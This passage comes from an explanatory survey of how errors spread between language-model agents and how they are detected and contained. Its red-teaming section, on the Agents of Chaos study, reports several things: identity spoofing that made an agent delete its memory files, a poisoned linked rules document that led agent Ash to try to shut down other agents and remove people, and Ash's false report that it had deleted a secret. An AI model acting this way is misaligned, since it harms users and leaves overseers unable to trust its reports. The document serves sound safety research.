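Real conversations change in many ways at once, and a differently trained partner might also break the pattern by raising a new subject. But the example shows why mixing models doesn't necessarily produce a compromise, since the model with the stronger habits could determine the tone of the conversation.

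### Six agents in a live laboratory

Conversations outside controlled experiments have no fixed number of turns, and agents can take notes and act between messages. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email, chat, file access and memory that lasted between conversations. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools and messaging services. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 talking to the agents and trying to make them fail.

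Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. The two groups were on separate chat servers, and the study's main exchanges between agents took place within a single group. These exchanges were therefore between copies of the same model, although the copies had different files and experiences.

The study consists of individual cases. One case is enough to show that a failure can happen, but the researchers did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so no one can work out how often it happens. People also prompted most of the agents' actions. The set-up let people other than the owner talk to the agents directly, against OpenClaw's own security advice, so a properly secured system might fail less often.

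In the longest reported exchange, a researcher told the agents Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, starting with a question about how agents coordinate. The February preprint of *Agents of Chaos* gives the length as nine days or more and about 60,000 tokens. The later web version gives about one hour and links to the chat logs, so its figure is better. In that time, the agents designed a protocol for working together, then shut down the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. This fits Anthropic's finding that two copies of a model may end a conversation fairly soon if they can.

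An earlier exchange between the same agents shows that an agent can recognize another's mistake without correcting it. Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second Flux and started posting its source code to compare itself with this supposed twin. Ash correctly identified the mistake but did not intervene. Flux resolved the confusion by itself after about six minutes.

### Agreement, correction and forgetting

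Two agents, Doug and Mira, once reached the right conclusion using a check that would not have exposed a mistake. A researcher emailed them both, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and warning that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and chat accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the message as a trick. But they verified this using a reply from Andy's chat account, where an impostor would also have claimed to be Andy. Each agent then treated the other's verdict as support for its own. If someone really had stolen the account, both agents would have been wrong, and talking for longer would only have made them more confident.

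On another occasion, a researcher asked each of the two agents separately to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When they later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug pointed out that the researcher had made the same series of requests to both of them, starting with harmless questions and moving on to their files. Mira accepted this and promised to refuse such requests in future. Doug had given Mira a fact it could use to reassess the request, so Mira wasn't simply giving in to pressure. But Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files, so Mira might have complied again once the conversation had left its context.

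Ash lost a correct judgement in a similar way. When a researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash checked the account's permanent ID and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation. This time, Ash accepted the false identity and deleted its memory files on request. A long-running agent can therefore make a mistake it has already avoided, unless its software carries the earlier judgement into the new conversation.

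The agents resolved mistakes more easily when they could test a claim. Doug sent Mira instructions for downloading research papers, assuming they had the same set-up. Mira tried them and reported that it had no browser and that the website was blocking its download. Doug suggested another address, which worked. The failed download had shown that the first method didn't work on Mira's machine, so neither agent had to judge whose account was more convincing.

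Memory can also preserve false or harmful content. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a set of rules for the chat server and to store a link to them in its memory. The researcher later edited the linked document, adding instructions that led Ash to try to shut down other agents and remove people from the server. Ash refused about half the time at first but eventually complied in every case after the researcher reworded the instructions. It also shared the link with Jarvis without being prompted, so correcting Ash alone would not have been enough.

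The case closest to an error cascade began with a false report of success. A researcher had sent Ash a fictional password and asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for this, so with her approval it reset its local email program instead. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the online mailbox. After Ash described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for accessing and deleting the password without permission. That agent repeated the false claim that the password had been deleted. It was also wrong about permission, since the researcher had shared the password herself and approved the reset. The accusing agent came from outside the laboratory and may have used a different model, but the published account doesn't identify the model.

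### A social network of agents

Moltbook, where language model agents post, comment and vote, could provide evidence on a much larger scale, since 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks. What they write stays available for others to use later. *Conversable Complexity* (2026), a review of research on groups of language model agents, describes Moltbook's archive as a way to study such agents in a lasting social environment.

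Some of the early findings suggest less drift than the Claude conversations do. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Li, 2026) found that the agents' behaviour depended mainly on the file that describes their personality and much less on how other agents responded. OpenClaw adds this file to the context at every turn. A detailed description may limit drift better than the short, open-ended prompts that Anthropic used. But the customers in *Echoing* often departed from their role description even though it was in their context throughout.

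Drift may last longer when an agent can edit its own personality file, since each edit affects all its later conversations. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* mentions documented cases in which such edits changed an agent's personality and led to hostile behaviour. It also cites a study of posts in which agents developed a lobster-themed religion, so groups of agents, like pairs, can build on a shared idea.

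These findings don't show how differently trained models handle a contradiction over a long exchange. To study that on Moltbook, researchers would need to know which model wrote each post, whether a person had told the agent what to write, and which of the disputed claims was true.

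## How can an error cascade be detected?

Anyone with a full transcript that shows which model wrote each reply can trace an error claim by claim. To find out why a model adopted the error, researchers usually have to rerun part of the conversation. Detecting a cascade as it happens is harder still, because the later turns don't exist yet and there is often no reference answer to check against. The automatic detectors tested so far miss many errors and raise many false alarms.

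### Tracing claims through a transcript

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split each reply into claims. Replace pronouns with the names they stand for, and keep hedges such as "around" or "probably".
2. Match claims about the same fact across turns, including turns by the same model.
3. Label each matched pair as agreeing, contradicting or unrelated.
4. Check every claim against a reference, such as a document or a calculation, and mark it as true, false or unsupported.
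5. Record which model stated each claim first, which model adopted it and when, and whether the adopter asserted the claim or only relied on it.

A program can match claims with embeddings, as Jamshidi and colleagues did. This finds claims about the same fact, but it doesn't establish whether they conflict, since "opened in 1878" and "opened in 1887" are almost the same sentence. A second program or a language model has to compare the dates. Matching first also prevents many false alarms. Without it, two replies with 20 claims each would require 400 comparisons, and wrongly flagging 1% of them would produce four false contradictions.

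A contradiction opens when a claim conflicts with an earlier one. It closes when a model withdraws its claim or asserts the other one instead. This counts as closure by evidence if the model relies on a reason that someone could check, and as giving way otherwise. A contradiction stays open if both models stop mentioning it, and repeats of the same disagreement count only once.

Suppose the town's archive shows that the bridge opened in 1887, had four spans, consisted of iron and charged tolls until 1902, and that the town replaced it in 1931. Models A and B discuss the bridge for six turns, and both can open the engineer's drawing:

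| Turn | Model | Claims | Opens | Closes | Open after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Opened in 1878; four spans; iron | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | B | Opened in 1887; three spans; tolls until 1902 | Date, spans | – | 2 |
| 3 | A | Four spans, according to the drawing; opened in 1878; tolls until 1912 | Tolls | – | 3 |
| 4 | B | Four spans, as the drawing shows; opened in 1878 after all; tolls until 1902 | – | Spans, date | 1 |
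| 5 | A | Tolls until 1902 after all; replacement in 1931; steel; stood for 53 years | Material | Tolls | 1 |
| 6 | B | Stood for 53 years because it had more iron than it needed | – | – | 1 |

Four contradictions arose, and three were resolved. Evidence settled the one about the number of spans. The two about the date and the tolls ended when a model gave in. The contradiction about the material was still unresolved at the end, because A contradicted its own first reply and B mentioned iron again.

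When one model gave way to the other, they ended up with the wrong date but the right year for the tolls, so the record should also show which side was right. The number of open contradictions fell from three to one at turn 4, when both models came to share the wrong date. A used that date at turn 5 to calculate the 53 years, and B adopted the result at turn 6.

A program that compares claims only in pairs would miss the conflict between these three: the bridge opened in 1887, it stood for 53 years, and a new one replaced it in 1931. Any two of these claims are compatible, but a bridge that opened in 1887 and stood for 53 years would have lasted until 1940. The program therefore has to check calculations as well as pairs.

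Some cascades contain no contradiction. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026), a paper on agents that look up documents, describes cascades in which confidence grows from one stage to the next or misleading context distorts the later stages. Such a cascade appears as a gradual shift over the whole process, so the record should include how confidently the model states a claim in each reply.

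### What final answers and agreement hide

If a user asks A and B when the tolls ended, both correctly answer 1902. A test of final accuracy would score this conversation as fully correct, although its last reply still relies on a false date. If the user asks how long the bridge stood, the models agree just as well on a wrong answer, 53 years.

Models also agree too early and too easily for their agreement to be informative. In the seven-round debates in *Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), the models first agreed within two rounds in 99% of cases. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91% of successful debates, so a right answer doesn't show that the discussion leading to it was sound.

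Average accuracy also does not show changes that cancel out. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, reading each other's reasoning corrected as many group answers as it made wrong.

### Which comparison shows the cause?

B changed its answer from 1887 just after A repeated 1878. The transcript doesn't show whether the repetition caused the change or whether B had low confidence in 1887 and would have changed its answer anyway.

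Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that labels on a finished transcript can't separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. In their own attempt with ActBench, a set of attacks on agents, responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks. That figure isn't evidence that the route is especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the tasks in the analysis used it, so the count mostly reflected how the designers had built the test.

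To find the cause, researchers have to change something and let the models continue. Suppose they save the conversation as it stood before turn 4 and have B write its reply 50 times under each of three conditions:

| What B receives | How often B gives up 1887 |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | 30 of 50 |
| A request to reconsider, without any of A's replies | 10 of 50 |
| The conversation with a neutral message in place of A's second reply (turn 3) | 15 of 50 |

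B changes its date 20% of the time without A's replies and 60% of the time with them, so A's replies raise the rate by 40 percentage points. Hao and colleagues used this kind of control to separate conformity from ordinary instability. Replacing A's second reply lowers the rate from 60% to 30%, which means that this one message accounts for about half of the changes. Each difference has a margin of error of just under 20 points, which is why a handful of reruns isn't enough.

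The replacement message should be about as long as the original, since deleting a message also shortens the context. To find out how the whole conversation would have ended, researchers also have to let both models rewrite every later turn. If they only deleted A's second reply from the finished transcript, B's concession at turn 4 would remain with nothing to explain it.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) automates a similar test. It regenerates one step with the same model, reruns everything after it and measures how the range of outcomes shifts. Some steps matter only in combination, so it also estimates Shapley values, which divide the effect among steps by averaging what each adds to different combinations of the others. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that the method was validated on only two artificial causal models.

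Researchers can seed an error by writing a wrong date, such as 1878, into A's first reply. They then know where the error started and can follow it through later turns. They also need runs in which A's first reply gives the correct date, because B might write 1878 on its own. The difference between the two sets of runs shows how much the seeded error contributed.

A seeded error is more useful if it resembles mistakes that models make. In *CORRECT*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) seeded more than 2,000 successful runs of multi-agent systems with errors modelled on failures that people had labelled. Human annotators took 47% of the seeded errors for genuine ones and recognised only 42% of the genuine ones. They evidently couldn't tell the two apart, although another model might still react differently to a seeded error than to a genuine one.

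These comparisons assume that the restored conversation matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program replaced the language model. In every state, the five copies restored from the snapshot behaved exactly like one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved it too, the differences disappeared.

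The final result was the same in every case, so comparing outcomes would not have exposed the fault. Exact replay may be impossible for models that run on a company's servers. Researchers can instead continue the unedited conversation many times and check whether the results vary as the original runs did.

Editing a message doesn't undo what an agent has already done. If an agent deleted a file because of a false claim, correcting the claim in the history doesn't restore the file. To measure the claim's full effect, researchers have to restart from before the deletion.

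### Measuring drift from round to round

When there is an answer key, a simple way to follow a debate is to grade its answer after every round. Becker and colleagues define a measure called FOCUS as the change in the grade:

FOCUSᵣ = M(answer in round r) − M(answer in round r − 1),

where M is 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for a wrong one. A debate has "problem drift" when these changes add up to less than zero, and it has recovered once the sum returns to zero or more. If a summary scores 0.90, 0.80 and then 0.85, the changes are −0.10 and +0.05, so the debate has recovered only half of what it lost.

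The main experiment used three copies of Llama-3.1-70B with different expert personas. About 7 to 16% of debates drifted at some point on multiple-choice questions, compared with 75 to 89% on summaries, paraphrases and translations. The higher figures probably overstate the problem, because the grade for these texts measures similarity to a reference text, which even a slight rewording can reduce. On a multiple-choice question, drift means that the group abandoned a right answer. On MMLU-Pro, 8.7% of debates ended with a worse answer than in the first round and 4.0% with a better one.

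A falling grade doesn't prove that an error spread. Eight experts read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and most often found a lack of progress (60 cases) or low-quality feedback (45). They found gaps in knowledge and faulty logic in 28 cases each, and none of the listed problems in 29. Someone would still have to trace the claims to find out whether one model's mistake caused the decline.

FOCUS requires an answer key, so Becker and colleagues also tested DRIFTJudge, a model that compares the answers from two successive rounds to detect whether the debate has drifted. On MMLU-Pro, its classifications were correct 91% of the time, but it detected only 57% of the drifts, and only 15% of its warnings were correct.

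The published rates imply that the debates drifted in about 24 of every 1,000 comparisons. The judge would catch 14 of these and raise 78 false alarms. A judge that never gave a warning would be right 97.6% of the time, so accuracy is the wrong measure for a detector of rare events.

### Warning one round ahead

Pitre and colleagues tried to predict errors before they start, using the 304 paired debates that GPT-6 Luna had labelled without knowing the outcomes. The labels covered premature consensus and two kinds of failed recovery. Recovery from a disagreement fails when nobody settles it on its merits. Recovery after a member answers "unknown" fails when a member keeps abstaining or copies another's answer without examining the reasons for it.

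The early-warning model uses 40 measures based on the debaters' answers and stated confidence, not the text of their messages. These include how many different answers there are, how many members have just changed theirs, whether anyone has returned to an earlier answer, and whether the majority is more confident than the minority. A random forest, which combines the predictions of 300 decision trees, then estimates whether an error will start in the next round. The researchers trained it on 151 pairs, tested it on the remaining pair and repeated this for every pair.

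They compared it with simple rules and with GPT-4.1-mini as a judge that read the debate so far. In the table, precision is the share of debates with a warning that really had the error, and recall is the share of debates with the error that received a warning before it began:

| Error | Debates with the error | Rule: warn when answers differ (precision / recall) | Model judge (precision / recall) | Early-warning model (precision / recall) |
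|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 44% | 45% / 97% | 46% / 46% | 60% / 69% |
| Failed recovery after disagreement | 45% | 46% / 96% | 46% / 33% | 52% / 70% |
| Failed recovery after "unknown" | 31% | 32% / 98% | 72% / 63% | 88% / 74% |

The rule catches nearly every error because it flags nearly every debate. Its precision is therefore close to the share of debates that contain the error. The early-warning model is more selective but misses between a quarter and a third of the errors. The phrase "very high recall" in the paper's introduction fits the simple rules better than the trained model.

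The early-warning model offers only a modest practical gain for two of the three errors. For failed recovery after a disagreement, it was right in 58% of debates, compared with 55% for never warning. For failed recovery after "unknown", a rule that warns whenever a member abstains had a precision of 74% and a recall of 92%, which is about as good overall as the trained model. The gain was larger for premature consensus, where the model was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% for never warning. A newer judge than GPT-4.1-mini might have done better.

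The labels limit how well any such model can perform. Luna labelled the debates for premature consensus in two runs, and even among the debates that both runs marked, they agreed on the starting round in only 81%, so a warning could be right by one run's labels and wrong by the other's. Premature consensus was also about as common in debates that ended correctly as in those that didn't. A warning therefore predicts that a group is about to agree without checking, but doesn't indicate that its answer is wrong.

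### Finding the reply where things went wrong

After a failure, developers want to know which agent caused it and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They collected 184 failed runs in a test set called Who&When. The 126 runs of automatically generated teams average about nine steps, and the 58 runs of Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, average about 52.

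Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs, and each was unsure about 15 to 30% of the labels before they discussed them. Language models did poorly whether they were given the whole log at once, given it step by step, or asked to repeatedly choose which half contained the mistake. Their best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent that made the mistake and 14.2% for naming the exact step.

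Naming the agent that made a mistake is easier than finding the step where it happened, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, because one agent may write many of the steps. If a manager agent wrote half of the log, a detector could correctly blame the manager without finding the mistake.

Yu and colleagues improved the search by storing short descriptions of past failures, including their typical signs and circumstances, and giving the model those most similar to the new case. This raised GPT-5's exact-step accuracy from 18.3% to 38.1% on the generated teams and from 8.6% to 17.2% on the hand-designed system, a gain of only five logs (from 5 to 10 out of 58). GPT-5 still reached 12.1% on the hand-designed system with randomly chosen descriptions, so part of the gain there may come from having any examples of failure.

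Newer methods reconstruct how information moved between agents. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final answer and follows task handoffs, repeated figures and quoted phrases back to earlier steps. It then gives a model the relevant steps in detail and a brief outline of the rest. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces which steps used information from which others and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. A model then judges which correction would have made the run succeed.

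Exact-step accuracy on Who&When is now much higher, though still below half on the longer logs:

| Method | Judging model | Correct answer supplied | Hand-designed system | Generated teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once, as Luo and colleagues reran it | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 3.5% | 39.7% |
| Yu and colleagues, as Luo and colleagues reran it | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 32.8% | 47.6% |
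| Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 32.8% | 52.4% |
| Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 29.3% | 54.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | 32.8% | 50.0% |

A more capable judge doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 62% of the 58 longer logs but found the exact step in only 2. How the software organises the log also matters.

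It is less clear which of the newer methods is best. Luo and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer to each task and Liao and colleagues did not, yet both methods found the faulty step in about 45% of all logs. A lead of two percentage points across the whole set is only about four logs.

Accuracy is much lower on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps each. Without the correct answers, Luo and colleagues' method found the exact step in 22 to 24% of runs and came within five steps in 33 to 36%, with an average error of about 35 steps. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that first filtering for unusual behaviour improved the step accuracy of six methods by 7.7%, so choosing what the judge reads seems to help in general.

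These methods work only once someone knows that the run failed, so they can't detect a cascade during the conversation. They also look for a single decisive error, but a cascade needs both a mistake and a model that adopts it. In the six-turn example, B could have prevented the wrong answer of 53 years by keeping 1887 at turn 4 and persuading A, but the definition counts only A's first reply as the decisive error because it came earlier. When the two models were trained differently, the reason B gave way matters just as much as A's mistake.

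Most of the labels are also judgments about what a correction would have done, since neither the human experts nor Liao and colleagues' judge reran the conversations. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, a later test set, Who&When Pro, takes its 12,326 labels from reruns with one inserted error.

### How measurement errors add up

Small errors at each step of the tracing procedure can combine to make it miss many contradictions. Suppose a program finds 90% of the claims in a transcript and all its mistakes are independent. It then finds both sides of a contradiction 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. If it matches 90% of these pairs correctly and labels 90% of the matched pairs correctly, it detects about 66% of the contradictions.

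Claim splitting can also change the meaning of a reply. A program might split "Opened in 1878, the bridge stood for 53 years" and keep the 53 years but drop the opening date that the number depends on. If it shortens "opened around 1880" to "opened in 1880", the result contradicts 1878, although the original replies were consistent. A person should therefore split a sample of replies by hand and report how many claims the program missed, invented or altered.

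Comparing claims with a reference by similarity can also understate errors in details, because a sentence with the wrong year may be very close to the correct sentence. The rule-based part of Jamshidi and colleagues' error score could therefore rate a wrong year as less serious than a true statement in unusual words. Dates, names and quantities need an exact comparison.

A language model that judges claims from memory can share the mistakes it is supposed to detect. If the judge and model A were like the earlier pair with an error correlation of 0.5, the judge would accept 60% of A's errors on yes-or-no questions. Becker and colleagues used the same model as debater and judge so that any improvement would come from their method and not from a stronger judge, but such a judge is prone to the same mistakes as the debaters. A judge from another developer may help a little, and one that can read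 the town's archive would help much more.

Models also find it hard to notice errors as they happen. When Yu and colleagues asked models during a run to identify inserted errors, the models named the exact step 21% of the time if the error changed the final answer and 17 to 18% of the time if it didn't.

The wording of the judge's instructions also affects which errors are found. Pitre and colleagues labeled 35% of successful debates as having communication errors, but only 18% of failed ones. They attribute this difference mainly to using different prompts for the two groups, since the prompt for successful debates turned up many minor errors. Studies should use the same prompt for both groups and hide the outcome from the judge.

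Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when cascades are rare. If π is the share of runs with a cascade, r the recall and f the share of other runs that trigger a false alarm, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Suppose cascades occur in 5% of runs, and a detector has 90% recall and a false alarm rate of 10%. In 1,000 runs, 50 contain a cascade, and the detector catches 45 of them. It also raises 95 false alarms among the other 950 runs, so only 45 of its 140 alarms (32%) are correct. To make 80% of the alarms correct with the same recall, its developers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 1.2%.

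Precision would fall further for Pitre and colleagues' warnings of premature consensus. Their published precision and recall imply a false alarm rate of about 36%. If only 5% of debates had this error, about 9% of the warnings would be right. A user therefore learns little from precision on a balanced test set unless the study also includes the false alarm rate.

A second detector can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If two such detectors each have 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, both would raise an alarm in about 40 of the 50 cascades and in only 9 or 10 of the other 950 runs, so they would be right in 81% of the runs that both flag. The improvement would be much smaller if both detectors misread the same replies.

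### What a study of mixed-model dialogues should report

A reader can't compare two studies, or tell a cascade from ordinary instability, without at least these measurements:

- The exact version of each model, the speaking order, the number of turns, and what each model could read at each turn.
- Each model's accuracy alone and after reconsidering alone, along with the results of a same-model team that used the same number of replies.
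- The number of correct-to-wrong and wrong-to-correct flips for each model, and how many of its answers were right and wrong beforehand.
- The number of claims and of false claims at each turn, since an amplification factor based only on shares can hide a growing number of errors.
- The number of open contradictions at each turn, how many closed through evidence and how many because a model gave way, and how often the right side prevailed.
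- Adoption rates for true and false claims in each direction, because A may be much more likely to adopt B's claims than B is to adopt A's.
- At least one comparison that changes the conversation, either by seeding an error or by replacing a message, with the number of reruns and the margin of error.
- The precision, recall and false alarm rate of any automatic judge on a sample that people have labelled, and how often cascades occurred in ordinary runs without seeded errors.

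## Which checks stop an error from spreading?

The checks with the largest measured effects compare claims with outside evidence before another model builds on them, and they change what that model reads. Checks that rely on models judging each other's reasoning have helped less. Most of the tests used older models, and only a few used teams of differently trained models.

### Checking at every handover

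*The Hallucination Snowball* compares early and late checks in its four-agent pipeline for company reports. The researchers ran three versions of the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one without checks, one with a single check after the last agent, and one with a check at each of the three handovers. The checker was an ordinary program that compared figures with reference values and accepted differences of up to 2%. At the handovers, it marked each wrong figure with an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected one.

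| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without any seeded error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Errors are easier to catch early, while they are still figures that the program can look up. Later agents turn them into growth rates and explanations, so the share of errors that escaped rose steeply from one check to the next.

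However, the comparison exaggerates the importance of timing, because the check at the end only reported errors, which no agent could then correct. The first two versions therefore produced their reports in the same way, and the 2.3-point difference between them must be chance. A fairer test would send the final report back to the writer with a list of the wrong figures, although the writer would also have to find everything derived from them.

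The paper recommends investing in the first handover before the others, but it didn't test a version with a check only there. The first check flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% of all the errors still appeared in the analyst's text. The analyst must therefore have repeated at least about 46% of all the errors despite the notes, though perhaps sometimes only to correct them. In the writer's text, 24.6% of the errors remained, after the second check had flagged many of the same ones again. Repeating the warnings may therefore have mattered as much as giving them early.

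The three checks added about 0.9 seconds in total, while each agent took 3 to 5 seconds. Their effect on quality is less clear. The quality score was 0.51 lower than in the version with a check at the end and 0.23 lower than in the version without checks, but those two versions differed by 0.28 even though they worked identically. The score also measures internal consistency without checking the report against the filings, so a coherent report about a wrong figure can score well.

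In 87 of the 266 cases where the program caught an error, the wrong figure disappeared but the correct one never replaced it. The program itself rejected a correct figure only once, but it needs reliable reference values. The researchers didn't test errors smaller than 5%, which the program's 2% tolerance would make harder to catch. They also used copies of one model throughout, so a differently trained analyst might follow the notes more or less reliably.

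### Documents help more than extra debaters

When no member of a group knows the right answer, documents can supply it. Pitre and colleagues compared debates that covered the same questions and differed in only one feature. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two question sets that require facts from several documents, access to evidence lowered the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 33 to 44 percentage points.

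Premature consensus and persistent wrong framing also became less common overall. Among the debates that still failed, errors of agreement made up a larger share, so documents don't stop a group from agreeing too early on a wrong reading of them. A single model would probably also answer more of these questions if it had the documents, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from stopping errors as they spread and how much from preventing them.

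Enlarging the team from three to seven members brought no such gain. Larger teams made fewer reasoning errors, but they overrode correct minorities more often and more often failed to recover after a member abstained. Adding a supervisor reduced switching back and forth between answers but did not reduce failures, and assigning roles had no detectable effect.

Giving debaters documents can also suppress a correct answer. If the documents are out of date, every debater may adopt the same outdated fact, and a model that learned the newer one would seem mistaken. All the debaters were open models, and the study can't show whether documents help mixed teams more than teams made of copies of one model.

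### Tracking which claims have support

Xie and colleagues built a protective layer that reads every message between agents before the recipient does. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into claims, and a small language model compares each one with a record of confirmed claims. What happens next depends on the result:

- **The claim follows from the record.** The layer forwards it.
- **The claim contradicts the record.** The layer returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the claim and forwards the rest.
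- **The record doesn't settle the claim.** The layer may check it against a knowledge base, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. If the claim remains unresolved, the layer forwards it with a warning and keeps it out of the confirmed record.

The fast mode skips the knowledge base. The balanced mode uses it only for messages from influential agents, such as those that summarise or make the final decision, and the strict mode uses it for every unsettled claim. The researchers tested all three in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph by placing a false claim in a message and following it to the final result. They also tested simple self-review, in which each agent checks its own message before sending it:

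| Method | Final result free of the false claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable result | Time per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |

The second column matters because a system can avoid every error by producing nothing. Two existing safeguards kept the false claim out of 79% and 76% of final results, but only 11% and 16% of their runs ended with a usable result.

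The paper's headline figure, "at least 89%", is the average for the fast mode, not a minimum for every setting. In LangGraph, that mode blocked only 58.3% of the false claims presented in a message as company policy. Without any protection, plainly worded false claims rarely reached the final result in most settings, although the outdated notice that the researchers had put in an agent's standing instructions got through more often. Most of the measured benefit therefore comes from blocking false claims worded to sound official or urgent, and the layer might help much less against ordinary mistakes.

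The layer must also be able to act on what it finds. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the blocking and rewriting, only 3.1% of runs avoided the false claim, compared with 2.2% without the layer. The runs with checks alone still used about 35,000 tokens each. The check at the end of the financial pipeline also could not act on what it found.

The spreading equations give a rough idea of how good such a check has to be. If it blocks a share q of the messages that carry an error, the transmission rate falls from β to (1 − q)β, and the error dies out if

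q > 1 − δ/(βρ).

With β = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, the check has to block more than 75% of these messages in a dialogue between two models, and more than 94% among five models that all read each other's messages. These figures assume that every message has the same chance of being blocked. But a check may miss the same claim every time, as the later checks in the financial pipeline mostly did, and that claim would then spread as if there were no check.

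The strict mode is hard to justify unless errors are common or very harmful. Suppose cascades would spoil 50 of 1,000 unprotected runs, and each run uses 7,400 tokens, as in one of Xie and colleagues' tests. At the rates in the table, the fast mode would use 14 million extra tokens to prevent about 44 cascades, or roughly 310,000 tokens per cascade. The strict mode would use another 36 million to prevent two or three more, or over 14 million tokens for each additional cascade.

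The layer could also reject a correct claim if it had already confirmed a false one. If it had wrongly confirmed 1878 as the date of the bridge, for example, it would return B's message with the correct date, 1887, as a contradiction and ask B to rewrite it. This is more likely if GPT-4o-mini, which splits the messages and judges the evidence, tends to miss the same errors as the agents. Unsettled claims only get a warning, so a correct claim made by only one model can still reach the next. Xie and colleagues don't compare mixed teams with teams of copies of one model, so it is unclear whether differently trained models respond to these warnings in the same way.

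### Comparing the reasoning of two different models

In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, Sakib and Das (2026) tested an exchange between two differently trained models. Microsoft's Phi-3 (14 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma-2 (9 billion) first answered multiple-choice questions separately. Each then read the other's reasoning alongside its own and answered again. Finally, Meta's Llama 3.2 read both sets of reasoning and both revised answers, and chose one of those answers.

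| Subject | Phi-3 alone | Gemma-2 alone | Phi-3 after exchange | Gemma-2 after exchange | Llama 3.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60.3% | 87.9% | 93.1% | 93.1% | 94.8% |
| Machine learning | 94.5% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| Networking | 83.7% | 90.8% | 91.8% | 89.8% | 88.8% |

Phi-3, the weaker model, got most of the benefit. The published counts imply 266 questions, on which Phi-3 corrected 37 wrong answers and abandoned 6 right ones, while Gemma-2 corrected 14 and abandoned 10. The judge was right on 250 questions, five more than Gemma-2 alone but two fewer than Phi-3 after the exchange, so adding the judge brought no clear gain.

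An exchange can hurt a model that is usually right, as happened on the networking questions. Gemma-2 corrected 5 of its 9 wrong answers but changed 6 of its 89 right ones to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell. By the flip formula, its wrong answers had to be nearly ten times as likely to change as its right ones to keep its accuracy the same, and they were only about eight times as likely.

The monitoring itself remains largely untested. Sakib and Das define the distance between two pieces of reasoning as

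d = 1 − sim(r₁, r₂),

where sim measures how similar they are in meaning, from 0 to 1. A large distance is supposed to show that the answer is uncertain and that an exchange may help. They also propose a score for each option that adds up the support from both models and subtracts a penalty for unresolved conflict. But the results cover only accuracy and changed answers, so they don't show whether a large distance predicts a mistake. If both models make the same mistake for the same reason, the distance will be small and the answer will look safe.

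The study also doesn't show how many corrections required the other model's reasoning, because neither model reconsidered its answer alone. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) includes that control in its test protocol. The exchange adds at least one more call to each model, and the study gives no figures for the cost. Both models date from 2024, and a pair of current models may make fewer errors that the exchange could correct and start with more right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

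### Protecting a correct minority

*Minority Sentinel* deals with the opposite danger, in which the majority outvotes a model that is right. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six test sets, debated for two rounds and voted. They split two to one on 686 questions, and the model in the minority was right on 175 of them. Accuracy would have risen from 74.3% to 84.3% if the vote had followed the minority on those 175 questions.

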